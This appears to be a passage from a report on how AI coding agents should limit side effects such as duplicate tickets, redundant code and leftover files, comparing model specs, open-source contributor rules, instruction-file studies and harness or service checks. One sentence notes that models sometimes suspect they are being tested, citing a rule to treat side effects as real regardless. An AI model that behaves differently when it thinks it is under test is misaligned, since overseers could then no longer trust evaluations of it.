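Companies that develop language models describe the behavior they want in prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a section on side effects. The model should tailor each action narrowly to its objective and avoid "bad surprises", meaning unexpected, lasting harm that the user may not have intended. It should prefer actions it can easily undo on its own, and disturb other people as little as possible. Before an irreversible step, it can back up the current state, do a dry run or write down how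 to undo the action.

The section's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and changing external documents, but not creating duplicate records or leaving files behind. A model could infer that opening a second ticket is an unnecessary side effect, but the section emphasizes lasting harm, and anyone can close a ticket. Like relative reachability, it gives little weight to small, reversible messes.

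OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the rule on controlling side effects moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but cites an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. It might matter in a shared workspace, where one user could tell an agent to skip cleanup and leave colleagues to deal with the leftover test servers.

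One requirement that stayed at the root level is that the model must treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The rule is sensible because models such as GPT-6 Astra sometimes suspect that they are being tested.

OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, one of the five values in the new edition, includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Care may be the best basis for a rule about clutter, because a considerate professional looks for an existing ticket before opening another. But the model has to know the norm and recognize that it applies.

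Anthropic relies even more on judgment. The January 2026 version of its constitution for the Claude models asks the model to behave like a conscientious professional who works carefully even when nobody will check and stays within the scope of the task. The model should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without waiting for an answer, such as by making its choices easy to reverse. The constitution has no specific rule about duplicate records, redundant code or leftover files.

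Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. In the new edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025), which studies how closely models follow such documents, describes significant gaps between developers' promises and their models' behavior.

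### What software projects ask of contributors

Open-source projects have written their own rules, mostly to protect the people who review changes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, reviewed 50 documents from 31 organizations and individuals, published between October 2025 and October 2026. Restricting who may contribute was the response that projects had most often adopted. (They found the documents through web searches and links from one news article, so the collection doesn't represent software projects in general.)

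| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| LLVM, a collection of compiler software | Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and contributors label AI-assisted changes |
| Rust, a programming language | Contributors disclose model-generated changes, arrange them in advance and test them well |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | The project automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for |
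| Ladybird, a web browser | Only maintainers may change the code |
| OpenAI's Codex | The project accepts no code from outsiders |

None of these rules, as Treude and Baltes describe them, requires a contributor to search for existing work or remove leftovers. Duplicate work also isn't among the five problems they sorted the complaints into. The most common complaint was that reviewers can't keep up.

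Rust's requirement to arrange a change in advance would still prevent many duplicates, because a maintainer who hears the plan before anyone writes the code can point out that somebody else is already working on it. LLVM's approval rule helps only if the approver checks for existing work, and the approver may know no more about the project than the agent does.

Barring outside contributors reduces duplicate pull requests, but it also excludes newcomers, who used to earn trust through visible contributions. Treude and Baltes found no measurement of whether any of the proposed or adopted changes improves review.

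### Do agents follow instruction files?

Many projects also address agents directly in a file called `AGENTS.md`, or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, which the harness adds to the model's context. These files typically describe the repository, explain how to run the tests and list the project's conventions.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four combinations of model and harness attempted each task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with a model-written file. The researchers also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an existing benchmark whose repositories had no developer-written files.

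The agents generally followed the instructions. They explored and tested more, which made them slower and more expensive, but they didn't solve significantly more tasks. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the existing benchmark and 2% on the new one, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the files had no effect. With a developer's file, Claude Code needed 45 steps per task instead of 41, and its average cost rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

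*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result for three Python repositories. General instruction files did not detectably improve correctness, although the study could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Giving the agent only selected parts of the file reduced how often it needlessly ran all the tests.

Both studies measured whether the code was correct, so their results don't show that instructions fail to prevent duplicates. An instruction file could have eliminated every redundant function without changing the success rates.

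The RepoReuse experiments did measure reuse. Giving agents a list describing each function, with encouragement to use it, helped much more than a general instruction to reuse existing modules. This fits the advice from Gloaguen and colleagues to include only specific requirements that the repository's other documentation doesn't already cover. "Avoid duplication" is too vague to change much, whereas "Search `pricing/` before adding a function that handles money" tells the agent to take a specific step that a reviewer can check.

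### Instruction, training, harness or service?

A team that wants agents to search before creating a ticket can put that instruction in the prompt, choose a model whose developer trained it to search first, build a search into the harness, or have the ticket system reject duplicates. These options differ in how much they guarantee and who has to do the work.

| Where the rule is | What it can guarantee | Who has to act | What gets past it |
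|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing, but it makes the behavior more likely | Anyone who can edit the prompt or instruction file | Agents that never load the file or lose it from their context |
| Training | Nothing in a single case, but lower rates wherever the model runs | The model's developer | Situations unlike those in training |
| Harness | Every call through its tools meets the check | The harness's developer, or the team that configures it | Shell commands and other harnesses |
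| Service | No client can break the rule | The service's owner | Anything that requires judgment |

Instructions are the easiest option and can cover things that no program can check, such as whether a new function is worth having. But they only work when the agent is able to follow them. For example, LIMBO's reminder to perform each action exactly once hardly helped when the network delivered a request twice.

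Training works even if the user has never thought about side effects. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a model for leaving users' edits alone. An ordinary team can't add a similar reward to a commercial model, and the developer can train against a harm only if it can measure it. It is easy to detect that a model reverted a simulated user's edit, but much harder to score whether a new function was redundant, especially when a separate copy may be the better choice.

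A harness can enforce a rule without relying on the model to remember or follow it. It can block a save if the file has changed since the agent read it, attach an idempotency key to every request, or delete expired test servers. But each team controls only its own harness. If a supplier's agent uses a different one, its requests reach the ticket system without those checks.

Only the service that hosts a workspace receives every request, so only it can enforce a rule on everyone, including people. GitHub, for example, lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, according to Treude and Baltes. Such a rule has to be simple enough for a program to apply, and the cap counts a duplicate the same as a valuable bug fix.

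Rules that a program can check exactly, such as "one open ticket per alert" or "no write to an outdated version", belong in the service if its owner will add them, and otherwise in the harness. Instructions and training suit the rest better. A system can also combine the two, as STORM did by checking versions automatically and telling agents to explain their changes in comments.

### Are strict rules worth the cost?

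The instruction-file experiments show that extra reading takes a nontrivial amount of time and money. But the 15 cents that a developer's file added to each of Claude Code's tasks is small compared with the value of a colleague's time. If cleaning up a duplicate takes ten minutes and each minute costs $1, the extra 15 cents pays off once it prevents one duplicate in 67 tasks. Nobody has measured how many duplicates such files prevent, so this is only a threshold. For a task in a private scratch folder, where there is nobody else's work to duplicate or damage, the extra reading may well be a waste.

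Reading before writing delays the user's result but often benefits someone else, so a user who wants a quick result has little reason to insist on it. Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing developers' work, used data on 22,000 developers to compare each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. Treude and Baltes report that the median time a change spent in review was more than five times as long in the high-adoption period. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and the figures don't show how much of the delay came from duplicates or poor code. Still, faster writing seems to have shifted work to reviewers.

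Asking the user questions uses up the attention they wanted to save. If an agent takes 200 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends about 33 minutes clicking. The user also stops reading the requests. OpenAI warned in its 2025 document that confirming trivial actions can train people to approve everything automatically, which would make the important confirmations useless.

OpenAI's remedy was to agree on a scope before the work starts, covering which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, when it has to stop and when it must ask. After that, the agent asks only if something falls outside the scope. In an example from the 2026 edition, described by KIberblick, an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first when a supplier's bank details have changed. The same principle works for shared files. An agent can create a branch without asking, but should ask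 before deleting one that has somebody else's commits.

Most precautions against duplicates don't require asking the user anything. Searching the ticket system, rereading a file or checking a creation record takes a tool call and none of the user's time. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit approvals, but not to skip these checks.

A project that requires a search for existing work should require it of everyone, since demanding more of agents than of people may seem unfair. People may duplicate each other's work just as often. Nakashima and colleagues cite an older survey by Steinmacher and colleagues in which duplication was a common reason for closing a pull request.

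Still, the effort of writing code used to limit how many unnecessary changes one person could submit. Ghostty's developers cited the loss of this limit as a reason for their policy. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Nakashima and colleagues found that 2.9% of agents' rejected pull requests were experiments rather than attempts at useful changes, including one that somebody opened just to see how Copilot would handle a task. The figure for people was 0.9%, but that was a single case, so the comparison is weak.

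One objection is that tidiness matters less when code is quick to write. If an agent can rewrite a module in minutes, it may also be able to find and merge five rounding functions whenever somebody needs to change them. A team could then tolerate some redundancy and clean it up occasionally, as Cursor recommends for its large parallel runs. This is reasonable for a prototype, but riskier for a program that people depend on, because a later agent may miss some of the copies. The agents in RepoReuse sometimes rewrote functions they had just read.

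Mistakes in code are also no less harmful when the code is easy to write. Charging a customer twice does the same harm even if the payment program took five minutes to write, and a forgotten access token is just as dangerous. Reviewing code still takes a lot of work. OpenAI's Codex project refuses outside code partly because its developers can easily produce the code themselves but would still have to check a stranger's version.

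Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, has proposed that outsiders submit prompts instead of code. Maintainers would improve a prompt and generate the code themselves. Two people could still send prompts for the same bug, but a maintainer would only have to compare two short texts before anyone wrote any code. Treude and Baltes found no project that had reported using this method.
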